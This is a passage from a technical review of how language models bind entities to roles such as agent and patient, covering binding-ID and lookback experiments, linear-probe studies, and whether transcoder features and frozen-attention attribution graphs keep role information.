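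(2) In the answer lookback, this ordering ID is the pointer back to the drink's token, and an attention head retrieves the word from there.

To test step 2, Prakash and colleagues paired each story with one that introduced the characters and containers in reverse order and used new drinks. In their example, the answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the paired one. They copied the final token's activation from the paired story into the original. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the final token already held the answer word by then. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer".

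"Beer" was the wrong answer for both stories, but it held the same place in the original story as "tea" did in the paired one. The copied activation must therefore have contained a location rather than a word, which is hard to explain without something like a pointer. In the test of step 1, exchanging activations at the drinks' tokens in layers 33 to 38 redirected the answer, as the account predicts. The mechanism was also found in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

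Freezing attention would remove the link between steps 1 and 2 from the graph. The OV circuit in step 1 carries the drink's ordering ID to the final token, so the graph might contain a feature there for "second drink", with an edge from "coffee". Step 2 uses that feature only to direct attention, so the feature has no outgoing edges in the graph. The answer would have a separate edge from "coffee", and the graph would not show that the two edges belong to one process. The character named in the question affects step 1 only through attention, so that name could look irrelevant.

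Repeating the same edits with attention patterns frozen could measure how much the attribution graph misses. Copying an activation from after layer 56 should still produce "tea", because that activation already contains the word. Copying one from between layers 34 and 52 should leave the answer as "coffee". If the model answered "beer" anyway, the pointer would be acting through something other than attention.

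### Three ways to find one answer

Experiments with two or three pairs can make binding look simpler than it is. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms. The positional mechanism selects a group by its place in the list, much like an ordering ID. The lexical mechanism selects the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model has found in an earlier step.

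Because all three mechanisms normally give the same answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts that separate them. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer, so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer.

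| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann's group | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

The experiment covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Two models were tested on all ten binding tasks and the rest on two. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for groups at the beginning and end. For those in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2b-it. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted position, so the positional signal seems to have been imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms matched the language models' next-token distributions with 95% agreement.

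The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. So a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it can store a pointer to Tim at "tea", retrieve that pointer and follow it back.

The prompt "The dog bit the man. The attacker was the" poses the same difficulty, since the vector at "dog" can't reflect the bite, which comes later. If the model solves it in the same way, a later token such as "man" or the full stop holds a pointer to "dog". An OV circuit would move the pointer to the end of the prompt, where it could activate a feature. A frozen graph might show this step, but it would miss the last one, from the pointer to "dog", because that would happen in an attention score.

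A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from a prediction of "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment has this problem and address it with a separate experiment. If the word is missing from the text, a pointer should fail but a prediction should survive. Freezing attention would be another check, because a prediction already present in the activation would still reach the output.

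The model may still answer correctly after a researcher removes one of these signals, as with the redundant matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt. The relative influence of the signals depends on the length of the list. Position explains most of the behaviour in short lists, and a sentence about one or two events is closer to those, so word order is an especially serious confound in tests of role binding.

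### Selection by content

Binding doesn't always depend on a match in attention. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in Tulu-13b, a model with extra training in following instructions, when they listed the options of a multiple-choice question before the question, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They took a text with the labels swapped and copied over its activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. This was almost enough to switch the labels. The tokens at those positions were the same in both texts, so their activations must have contained the label as well as the option.

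Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It suits attribution graphs because a transcoder could represent the combination as a feature such as "negative, labelled C". If an MLP layer forms the combination, the graph could show both its inputs and its effects. But the model still has to attend to the right option, and the graph would not show how it does that.

Small models trained from scratch give further evidence of selection by content. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture on two artificial tasks. One is a binding task with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the model should continue with "tall". In training, the names and attributes were arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time.

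They tested for binding IDs by averaging the activations at the final token, separately for questions about the first pair and the second. They then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated the vectors on half of the entities and tested them on the other half to make sure the vectors were not tied to particular words. In the standard transformer, the answer flipped to the other attribute in 100% of cases.

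Li and Webb also traced the process in two stages. To find the heads that retrieve the ID, they swapped the positions of the two pairs, which changes the ID but not the correct answer. The effect was concentrated in two heads in the earliest layer. To find the heads that retrieve the attribute, they swapped the attributes between the pairs, and the effect was spread over many heads in the third to seventh layers. An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns could plausibly show the ID reaching the final token through the early heads. If the later heads retrieve the attribute by matching that ID, the graph would again omit the match.

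That last step is uncertain because a network without attention also passed the flip test. Li and Webb trained a multi-layer perceptron that receives the whole prompt at once, and its answers flipped in 100% of cases. So finding a binding ID doesn't prove that attention uses it. In a transformer, though, the MLP layers could select an attribute only if attention heads brought both candidates to the same position and kept them distinguishable.

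The transformers did something similar on the other task. Each prompt gives one example of an ABA or ABB pattern and the start of another. The answer is "moon" after "dog cat cat, sun moon" (ABB) and "sun" after "dog cat dog, sun moon" (ABA). The transformers copied both candidates to the final position, keeping A and B in separate subspaces. Later layers transformed these subspaces according to the pattern, so that the right candidate reached the output.

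Results from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, support this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on one pattern and tested it on the other. In the first five layers, the probes tracked whether a token played the role of A or B, but from the eighth layer on, they tracked whether it was the correct answer.

This is selection by content, as in example B. If MLP layers select the answer, a transcoder might have a feature for "ABB pattern, with *moon* as B", and a frozen graph could show why the model answered "moon". The graph would not explain how the model recognised the pattern, because that depends on heads that attend from the third word to the earlier word that matches it. The probes and averages can't establish whether MLP layers or attention heads select the answer, because they describe the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of both.

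The training data strongly affected whether abstract roles appeared. Li and Webb varied how many words occurred in only one role. When every word could take either role, A or B, their intervention on the role flipped 98% of answers. When each word had a fixed role, the same intervention flipped almost none, although the models still answered nearly all ordinary test prompts correctly. With a small vocabulary, models trained on fixed roles failed when the researchers reversed the words' usual roles.

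Ordinary text lies between these extremes, which is another reason to test roles with nouns that are equally plausible in either role, such as "nurse" and "pilot". However, Li and Webb warn that their models reproduced only part of the mechanism known from large language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a large language model would behave.

### From boxes and drinks to agents and patients

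These results are relevant to role binding, but most of the tasks are easier because each slot takes a different kind of word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use names for one slot in a group and foods or drinks for another. Prakash and colleagues do much the same with characters, containers and drinks. Once a model has found the right group, it can choose "Tim" over "tea" from the wording of the question, because the answer to "who" must be a person. The wording doesn't help in the same way when the choice is between a dog and a man, since either can bite or be bitten.

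Binding IDs also differ from role bindings because they only mark which items belong together. In "The dog bit the man", the dog and the man belong to the same event, so they might well share an ID. The model then needs other information to determine which of them did the biting. Feng and Steinhardt successfully edited IDs in texts that link a name, a country and a hobby, but there too each item is of a different type.

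Other parts of the evidence should transfer better. When a text labels the roles explicitly, as in "Attacker: dog. Victim: man.", the labels and nouns are paired like the objects and boxes. The experiments then suggest quite strongly that a model would use attention to select the noun, and that a frozen graph would not show why the model selected that noun. The constraint behind the reflexive mechanism applies to every transformer with a causal mask, whatever the sentence is about.

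Some of Prakash and colleagues' stories come closer to a role swap. They state whether one character can see the other, for example that Bob can see Carla but Carla can't see Bob. Either name could fill either role, so word type doesn't identify the observer. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model forms a "visibility ID" that encodes the relation between the observer and the observed, and uses it in a further lookback to retrieve what the observed character did. If so, at least one large model represents an asymmetric relation between two people and uses it to direct attention. A frozen graph might contain a feature for that relation but would probably miss its effect on attention.

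Together, the experiments make it likely that models often select an entity through attention, at least when the text is a list of similar statements. They are much weaker evidence about how models assign agent and patient roles within a sentence, because almost none of the tasks require this.

A small change to the prompts would make these experiments test role binding. For example, a prompt could read: "The nurse thanked the pilot. The guard thanked the nurse. Who did the nurse thank?" The nurse appears in both events, so the pilot and the guard are both candidates, and only the nurse's role in each event distinguishes them. A researcher could copy activations between this text and one with the roles reversed, first with attention free to change and then with it frozen, to see whether the role affects where the model attends or is part of the information that attention moves. Passive versions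 of the sentences would control for word order.

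## Probing studies of who did what to whom

An attribution graph can show a role as a node only if the model's activations contain that role. The binding experiments don't settle whether activations contain agent and patient roles, because most of them test which person goes with which box, city or drink. Other studies have looked for agents and patients directly, usually by training a simple classifier to read them from activations. Their results seem to conflict. One group recovered the roles almost perfectly from activations at the end of a sentence, while another found hardly any trace of them there.

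### What a linear probe can show

The usual classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector:

- score = w · h + b

Here h is the vector at a chosen token and layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled sentences. A positive score could mean that the dog is the agent and a negative score that it is the patient. The researcher then checks how often the probe classifies new sentences correctly.

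Like a linear probe, a transcoder feature starts from a weighted sum of the entries in its input vector. If a probe can read a role from the vector that enters an MLP layer, a feature could in principle respond to that role, but the probe doesn't show that any trained feature does.

The main weakness of probes is that they can detect information the model doesn't use. In example A, a probe at "dog" would detect the agent feature whether later layers used it in attention, in an MLP layer or not at all. So a probe can't distinguish selection through attention from selection by content.

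Even neurons that respond mainly to agents may matter little for finding them. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) zeroed the neurons whose activity best separated agents from other roles, then measured how well a linear readout could still find agents. They used F1, which scores the overlap between the predicted and correct words from 0 to 100. The score fell by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small but by only 0.8 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In the Pythia models, the loss shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to nothing measurable at 410 million. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

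A probe can also succeed by relying on plausibility instead of grammar. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that earlier studies found role information in activations but often tested for it on natural text. Few sentences in natural text rely on grammar alone to identify the agent, because plausibility usually makes it clear.

Another problem is that training the readout may teach the task to the system. Griffiths and Musolesi measured this with four small transformers they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They froze the transformer layers and trained a linear readout to mark the answer to a question, such as "Who took a walk?", in the sentence after it. The readout scored 36 to 45, and 24 to 26 when the transformer layers were untrained. Training the whole model on the task raised the score to between 45 and 66.

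But training the readout could also change the word embeddings. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze those too, apart from one separator token, the advantage over untrained layers fell from 12–19 points to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was not significant in the two smaller ones. They distinguish "decodable" information, which a probe can extract from the model and its inputs together, from "emergent" information, which is in the pre-trained weights. Most of the information they recovered was decodable but not emergent.

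Their task also provides little evidence about role binding. Agents made up only about a fifth of the answers, and the sentences were not role-swapped. Because the question came first, the activations at a noun could reflect whether it answered the question rather than a role it has regardless of context.

### Reading roles at the end of a sentence

A better test uses sentences in which neither plausibility nor word order reveals the role. For *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 families of four sentences. Each family has the same two people and varies whether one of them is the agent or the patient, and whether that person comes first or second. The families cover three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions: active or passive sentences, clefts, relative clauses and datives.

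One worked example uses a doctor and a lawyer. After each sentence, the model had to answer the question "Who treated someone?"

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

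The number's sign depends on the doctor's role, and the doctor's position affects only the number's size. The model's answers in this family therefore depend on the role, although the model is much more confident when the doctor is the agent.

Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from three models, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The table gives the accuracy at the last token of the sentence when the probe had seen the same pair of nouns in training. Chance is 0.5.

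| Model | Full residual stream | Word-indexed subspace | Everything outside that subspace | Random subspace of the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.587 | 0.984 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.573 | 0.949 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.574 | 0.974 | 0.590 |

The scores for the full residual stream are higher than a probe could reach by reading word order and verb form separately. As in the passive test for example B, a weighted sum of the two cues can get at most three of the four active and passive cases right. Even with a perfect score on the other three constructions, such a probe would reach only about 94% overall. The models must therefore have combined the cues in some way by the end of the sentence.

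That combination could still be a by-product of passing the sentence through a large nonlinear network. An untrained copy of each model would be a useful baseline, like the one Griffiths and Musolesi used, but Dawlah and colleagues compared only different parts of the trained models' activations.

The models' answers also show that a model does not always use a role that a probe can read. Qwen answered the role question correctly for only 79% of the sentences, although the probe recovered the role with 98.9% accuracy.

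McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found further evidence that the end of a sentence contains this kind of information. They trained a separate six-layer transformer to rebuild the whole sentence from the vector at the full stop. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time, in all seven language models and at all five depths tested. Any of the 80 nouns could be the subject or the object, so the vector had to record which was which. But these sentences were all active, so the first noun was always the agent.

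### A readable description that loses the role

The word-indexed subspace in the table above is a part of the residual stream that Anthropic researchers described earlier in 2026. Each of its directions corresponds to a word in the vocabulary, and moving along that direction makes the word more likely on average. Dawlah and colleagues approximated each activation with a sum of up to 16 of these directions and trained a probe on these approximations.

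The probe did slightly worse here than on a random subspace of the same rank. Some of the most active directions belonged to grammatical words such as "noun", "verb" and "Passive". These directions can indicate that a sentence is passive without indicating who did what. A more flexible quadratic probe, which can multiply parts of the activation together, did not help. It scored 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B at the person's own token.

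The result shows that a sparse, readable description can lose a role that the full activation contains, but not whether transcoders lose it too. It is only an analogy for attribution graphs, because the subspace is not a transcoder dictionary, whose features need not correspond to words.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a subspace is irrelevant either. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at the person's token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on the role question fell from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on a control question about the same people held at 0.920. Removing a random subspace of the same rank barely reduced role accuracy. Yet a probe trained to read the role from the word-indexed subspace at that token was only 0.510 accurate on new nouns. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles, and removing the directions at the last token made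 almost no difference in any model.

The researchers also tried to change a person's role by pushing activations along a fitted "role direction". In Gemma-3-12B, this shifted the log-odds of the answer by +0.94 towards agent or −0.99 towards patient. But a real change in binding should affect sentences differently depending on the person's original role. By that measure, the push had no more effect than a push along the direction for someone who was not in the sentence. This is only weak evidence against a causal role direction, because a separate check on the strength of the edits failed in all three models.

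### Why a probe can fail on new nouns

The near-perfect scores came from probes trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the last token for the full residual stream was only about 0.28, which is below chance because the probe usually got the roles backwards. The reversal occurred with every source of activations, and the researchers attribute it to the probe's set-up. Whatever the cause, the result weakens any claim that the last token has a general direction for "agent".

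It also makes the within-pair scores harder to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues don't describe how they divided the sentences for that test, so some test sentences may have closely resembled the training sentences. The probe could have learned something like "the doctor is the agent" separately for each pair.

The account of sentence encodings by McCoy and colleagues suggests why this might happen. They approximate the vector at the full stop with a tensor product representation, in which every word vector is multiplied by a vector for its role:

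- encoding = W (Σᵢ wordᵢ ⊗ roleᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means that every component of one vector multiplies every component of the other, while W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. If the roles are agent and patient, exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the encoding by

- W [(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)]

up to its sign. The change depends on the two nouns as well as the two roles. A probe trained on "doctor" and "nurse" therefore learns a direction that need not work for "driver" and "passenger", even if the model uses the same role vectors for all four.

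McCoy and colleagues tested whether models combine words and roles systematically. They fitted the approximation without certain combinations, for example by never using "scientist" as a subject, and tested it on sentences that contained them. If the model stored every combination as an unrelated vector, the approximation could only place the words at random. With three unseen combinations, it would be right one time in six. For lists and two-clause sentences, it did substantially better than this baseline in all seven language models.

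This could explain why a single role direction fails on new nouns, but not the reversal, because unrelated directions would put accuracy near 0.5.

The problem is simpler at a noun's own token, because the model can add a role vector to the noun without recording which of two nouns the role belongs to. Binding IDs work in a similar way. Dawlah and colleagues found some transfer to new nouns at the noun's own token, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644 for the full residual stream.

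These scores are better than they look because the highest possible accuracy for these sentences is 0.75. The causal mask prevents any probe at the first noun from telling an active sentence from a passive one. Across all four constructions, a probe on a random subspace of Qwen's activations reached 0.713, compared with 0.594 for a probe on the full stream, which may have overfitted to the two training pairs.

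Some of this transfer could come from nearby words instead of an abstract role. The second noun follows "by the" in a passive sentence and "treated the" in an active one, and those words are enough to determine its role. A graph node at the second noun could therefore be labelled "agent" even though it represents "noun after *by*".

### Word order or role

The information a probe finds at the full stop may be mainly word order. McCoy and colleagues repeated their analysis on more complex sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses. They compared roles based on a word's grammatical position with roles based on its distance from the start and end of the sentence. The roles based on distance consistently gave a better approximation of the representation at the full stop.

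A record of the whole sentence is enough to work out who did what, but the model still has to compute this, possibly only when a question requires it. In that case, a graph might have nodes at the full stop for the words and their positions, but no node for the agent until the question arrives.

What a model represents also seems to depend on its task. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tasks such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Here they approximated the vectors at every input token, not just the full stop, and roles tailored to the task worked best. They also edited the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" by subtracting its vector as an adjective of the object and adding its vector as an adjective of the subject. After 98% of such edits in a task that required changing the tense, GPT-OSS responded as if the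 adjective described the subject.

The edits changed the model's output, so they are stronger evidence than a probe can give. In a further experiment, edits worked well when they followed sentence structure but poorly when they followed only word order. So GPT-OSS uses more than word order, at least when the task depends on structure.

The role information was also spread across tokens. When the researchers changed only the token of the word they were moving, accuracy dropped substantially, although changing a word's identity this way still worked almost as well as before. A researcher who looks only at the noun could therefore miss much of the role information.

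These experiments concern grammatical positions, such as subject and object, and don't test whether the model treats the agent of an active sentence like the agent of a passive one. Attention patterns could also change during the edits, so the experiments can't show whether the edited roles had their effect by changing those patterns or as content.

### Roles in attention patterns

Denning and colleagues compared hidden states with attention patterns and found clearer evidence of roles in attention. They first tested whether a sentence's overall representation reflects its roles, using BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. BERT reads text in both directions, while the other three are causal models. For each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", they measured how similar its vector was to those of two variants:

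- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same roles but different syntax
- "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same syntax but opposite roles

In all four models, the variant with opposite roles was closer to the original, but people rated the other variant as more similar to it.

The vectors could still encode the roles despite this result. Suppose syntax accounts for 10% of a vector's squared length and roles for 1%, and each occupies its own direction. Reversing the role component lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.98, while reversing the syntax component lowers it to 0.80. Sentences with opposite roles would then have more similar vectors than sentences that differ in syntax, even though a probe could read the roles perfectly.

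Denning and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers. They used 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in 12 structures such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". The classifier predicted from the difference between two sentence vectors whether the roles were the same or opposite. Each test used two structures absent from training.

Accuracy was mostly below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, did a little better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on the structures. Averaging the activations across all tokens gave broadly similar results to using only the last token's activations.

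The researchers then gave the classifier attention weights between the main words of each sentence, one head at a time. They could do this only for BERT, because the test needed words to attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The best head gave an accuracy of 0.79. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. The pattern held across most sentence structures, regardless of which person was the subject.

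Attention could contain a role that a linear probe misses in the hidden states, even though a head computes its pattern from those states. An attention score multiplies the vectors at two positions, so it can respond to a combination, such as a passive verb at one position and a noun after "by" at the other, that the probe can't read from either vector alone.

This resembles the version of example B in which a head's attention depends on the verb's form. If a causal model has such a head, a frozen-attention graph would leave out how the head identified the agent.

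The evidence from BERT can't establish that causal models do this. In "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", a causal model can't attend from "treated" to "doctor", which comes later. It could use a similar head at the full stop, where both nouns are available, but Denning and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test whether the head in BERT affects the model's predictions.

### Why the results differ

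The studies agree more than their headline numbers suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Where | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawlah and colleagues | Last token | Read a person's role, with familiar nouns | 0.975–0.989 |
| Dawlah and colleagues | Last token | Read a person's role, with new nouns | About 0.28 |
| Dawlah and colleagues | Person's own token | Read a person's role, with new nouns | 0.594–0.644 |
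| McCoy and colleagues | Full stop | Rebuild a simple active sentence | 1.00 |
| Denning and colleagues | Full stop, or BERT's opening marker | Judge whether roles match, with new structures | Mostly below 0.6 |
| Denning and colleagues | BERT's attention heads | Judge whether roles match, with new structures | 0.79 for the best head |

The highest and lowest scores both come from the end of the sentence, so token position doesn't explain the largest disagreement. But position does affect transfer to new nouns, which is better at a person's own token.

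Model size is a possible explanation, because Dawlah and colleagues used newer models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. But McCoy and colleagues recovered simple sentences perfectly from GPT-2-XL, an older and much smaller model, and Denning and colleagues saw no improvement with size among their four models.

The choice of test is a better explanation. Denning and colleagues tested their classifier on new structures, while Dawlah and colleagues held out nouns but report no test on a held-out construction. A probe could do well on familiar constructions by learning a separate rule for each, then fail on a new one.

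Judging whether two sentences match is also harder for a linear classifier than reading one role. Suppose a direction has the value +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the roles match and either +2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2. If both orders are equally common, the classifier can be right at most 75% of the time, however clearly the model represents the roles. The accuracy of 0.995 on some structures suggests this limit did not apply to every test, but the task may still have made the model's representation of roles look weaker than it was.

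The end of a sentence most likely contains enough information to identify the agent, in a form that depends on the nouns and perhaps on the construction. In an attribution graph, a node such as "agent is dog" is therefore more plausible at the full stop than a general "agent" node. The choice of test sentences also matters, because a feature that passes on one pair of nouns in active and passive sentences could still fail on another pair, or on a cleft such as "It was the man that the dog bit".

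## Whether transcoder features keep role information

An attribution graph could explain every attention pattern and still fail to show who bit whom. Transcoder features stand in for the model's MLP layers, and if none of them depends on role, no node can represent the role. The transcoder dictionary is therefore a separate possible cause of failure.

### The objection from relations

Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that a model's vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum has no order. A scene with a duck and a capybara is represented as "duck" plus "capybara", whichever animal is sitting on the other. Adding features for "on top" and "underneath" doesn't help, because both features are present in either case. Likewise, the list "dog, man, biting, agent, patient" fits both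 "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Attribution graphs have some protection against losing role bindings, because each node is a feature at a particular position. If "agent" is active at "dog" and "patient" is active at "man", the positions show which role goes with which noun. In an ordinary sentence, though, the causal mask prevents the first noun's position from encoding its role. That role has to be represented at a later token, such as the full stop, where features for both nouns and both roles may be active together.

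A model can preserve the order of two vectors x and y by applying a different matrix to each before adding them:

- r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now gives a different result. Wattenberg and Viégas note the resemblance to an attention layer, in which each head applies its own linear map to what it copies. The two heads in example B do this when they write the subject and object in different directions. The model's vector can therefore contain the relation, and the remaining question is whether a sparse dictionary preserves it.

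### Features for a noun in a role

In an idealised version of this scheme, Wattenberg and Viégas expect a dictionary to learn a separate feature for each concept in each slot. They call these "echo features" and consider them a nuisance, because nothing in the dictionary shows that two of them represent the same concept. But the duplication is useful for role binding. If the slots are agent and patient, the dictionary has one feature for "dog as agent" and another for "dog as patient", and the two sentences activate different ones. A list of these conjunctive features can express who did what, which is the natural reply to the objection.

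Representing N entities and R roles takes N + R features if entities and roles have separate features, but N × R if the features are conjunctive, with one for each entity-role pair. The table gives the totals for a hypothetical vocabulary of 10,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs and two roles.

| What each feature represents | Features needed |
|---|---|
| A noun or a role | 10,002 |
| A noun in a role | 20,000 |
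| A noun in a role of a particular verb | 20 million |
| A particular agent with a particular patient | 100 million |

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all its layers, which is ample room for one feature per noun per role, but not for one per pair of nouns. Features for nouns in roles are enough to represent a single event. But if one position has to summarise both sentences of "The nurse thanked the pilot. The guard thanked the teacher.", these features would identify two agents and two patients, but not which agent thanked which patient.

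Rare combinations may be a bigger problem than the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest Haiku CLT on about 16 billion tokens. A combination found once in ten million tokens would appear about 1,600 times, but one found once in a billion would appear only about 16 times. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each concept might be common enough for a dictionary to learn but the combination might be too rare. A dictionary could similarly have a feature for "dog as biter" and none for "dog as bitten".

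Binding IDs could be even harder to capture. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that IDs only need to differ from each other within a text, so they might not form directions that recur across texts, which would leave a dictionary nothing to learn. More encouragingly, Dai and colleagues found an ordering direction in Llama2-7B that was regular enough for a standard statistical method to detect.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger CLTs tended to have less general features. If "dog as agent" splits this way, one feature might cover active sentences and another passive ones. The passive test would then be misleading, because each feature would fail it even though together they represent the agent. A researcher could group them into a supernode, but the researcher would then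 be supplying a generalisation that the dictionary lacks.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many features onto their echoes. For roles, the transformation that maps "dog as agent" to "dog as patient" should also map "pilot as agent" to "pilot as patient". If it worked on nouns that weren't used to fit it, that would be good evidence that the dictionary represents roles systematically.

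### Measuring what a list of features leaves out

The dispute becomes more precise with a definition from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They work with images, but the definition applies equally well to sentences. Let F record which features are present, O record which combinations of features are present, and Z be the model's representation. The mutual information I(O; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. Part of that reduction may come simply from knowing which features are present, so Huang and colleagues remove it:

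- I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The equation holds because the combinations determine the features. Anyone who knows that a scene contains a blue circle also knows that it contains something blue.

Suppose half the sentences in a test say that the nurse thanked the pilot and half say the reverse. Every sentence contains a nurse, a pilot, an agent and a patient, so F is always the same. O has two equally likely values, so it carries one bit. A representation that only lists the features scores 0, and one that always separates the two cases scores 1. If a probe classifies 90% of the sentences correctly and errs equally often in both directions, the representation contains at least 0.53 bits about O.

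A researcher could calculate this quantity for the vectors *x* that enter the transcoder and for the feature activations *a* at the same layer and positions:

- loss in the dictionary = I(O; x | F) − I(O; a | F)

The loss can't be negative, because the transcoder computes its features only from those vectors. The second term is close to zero if the objection is right, and close to the first term if the dictionary has learned conjunctive role features.

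The researcher has to decide what counts as a basic feature before measuring anything. Huang and colleagues observe that an object at one level of description can be a feature at another. If F, the set of basic features, included "nurse as agent", it alone would determine who thanked whom, and the conditional information would be zero for every representation, however good.

Their own measurements give reason to be cautious about weak probes. They used images of 18 coloured shapes and the vision model DINOv2, which has one token that summarises the image and many others for its parts. The table shows how much of the available conditional binding information each probe recovered.

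| Tokens | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A linear probe on the summary token would have suggested that the model hardly binds features. A single transcoder feature is also linear apart from its threshold, so it might do no better, although many features together could. The results come from vision models, but a fair test of a transcoder should likewise use flexible probes and include the features at every position.

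### When the list changes for other reasons

Comparing two lists of active features works best if the lists change only when the relevant meaning does. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested something close to this condition with sparse autoencoders. They added up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active at the noun should stay active.

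Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active at the noun. Bolik and colleagues considered whether overlapping directions interfere with each other or more specific features replace general ones, but judged both explanations incomplete.

The graphs of two role-swapped sentences could differ in many features for reasons unrelated to roles. A sensible baseline would be the number of features that change after an edit that leaves the roles unchanged, such as adding "yesterday" to the sentence. Comparing feature values before the activation threshold is applied would also help. In Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues looked at lost features that had been active earlier in the network. About 80% had pre-threshold values close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. These features may have faded without anything specifically suppressing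 them.

These results come from dictionaries trained on the residual stream and from adjectives, so transcoders may behave differently when nouns exchange roles.

### What the fidelity scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues report several scores for how well a CLT and its graphs match the original model. The scores differ in how they treat attention, which matters for this question.

| Score | Result | Attention patterns |
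|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement, largest CLT for the 18-layer model | 50% | Recomputed |
| Completeness, one example graph | 0.80 | Frozen |
| Replacement, same graph | 0.61 | Frozen |
| Correlation between influence and ablation effects | 0.72 | Frozen |
| Similarity of perturbation effects, one layer later | About 0.8 | Frozen in both models |

Ameisen and colleagues checked whether the full replacement model, run without error corrections, had the same most likely next token as the original model. They counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for an independently trained cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small.

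Little of ordinary text depends on who did what to whom, so a CLT could reach these figures without preserving roles. But the same procedure would be a good test of roles if the full replacement model were run on questions about the nurse and the pilot. Because attention is free to change, a correct answer would mean that enough role information survives the substitution for the model to use, even if some of it bypasses the features. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret because other errors could cause it, so it would help to include a control question about the same people that doesn't depend on their roles.

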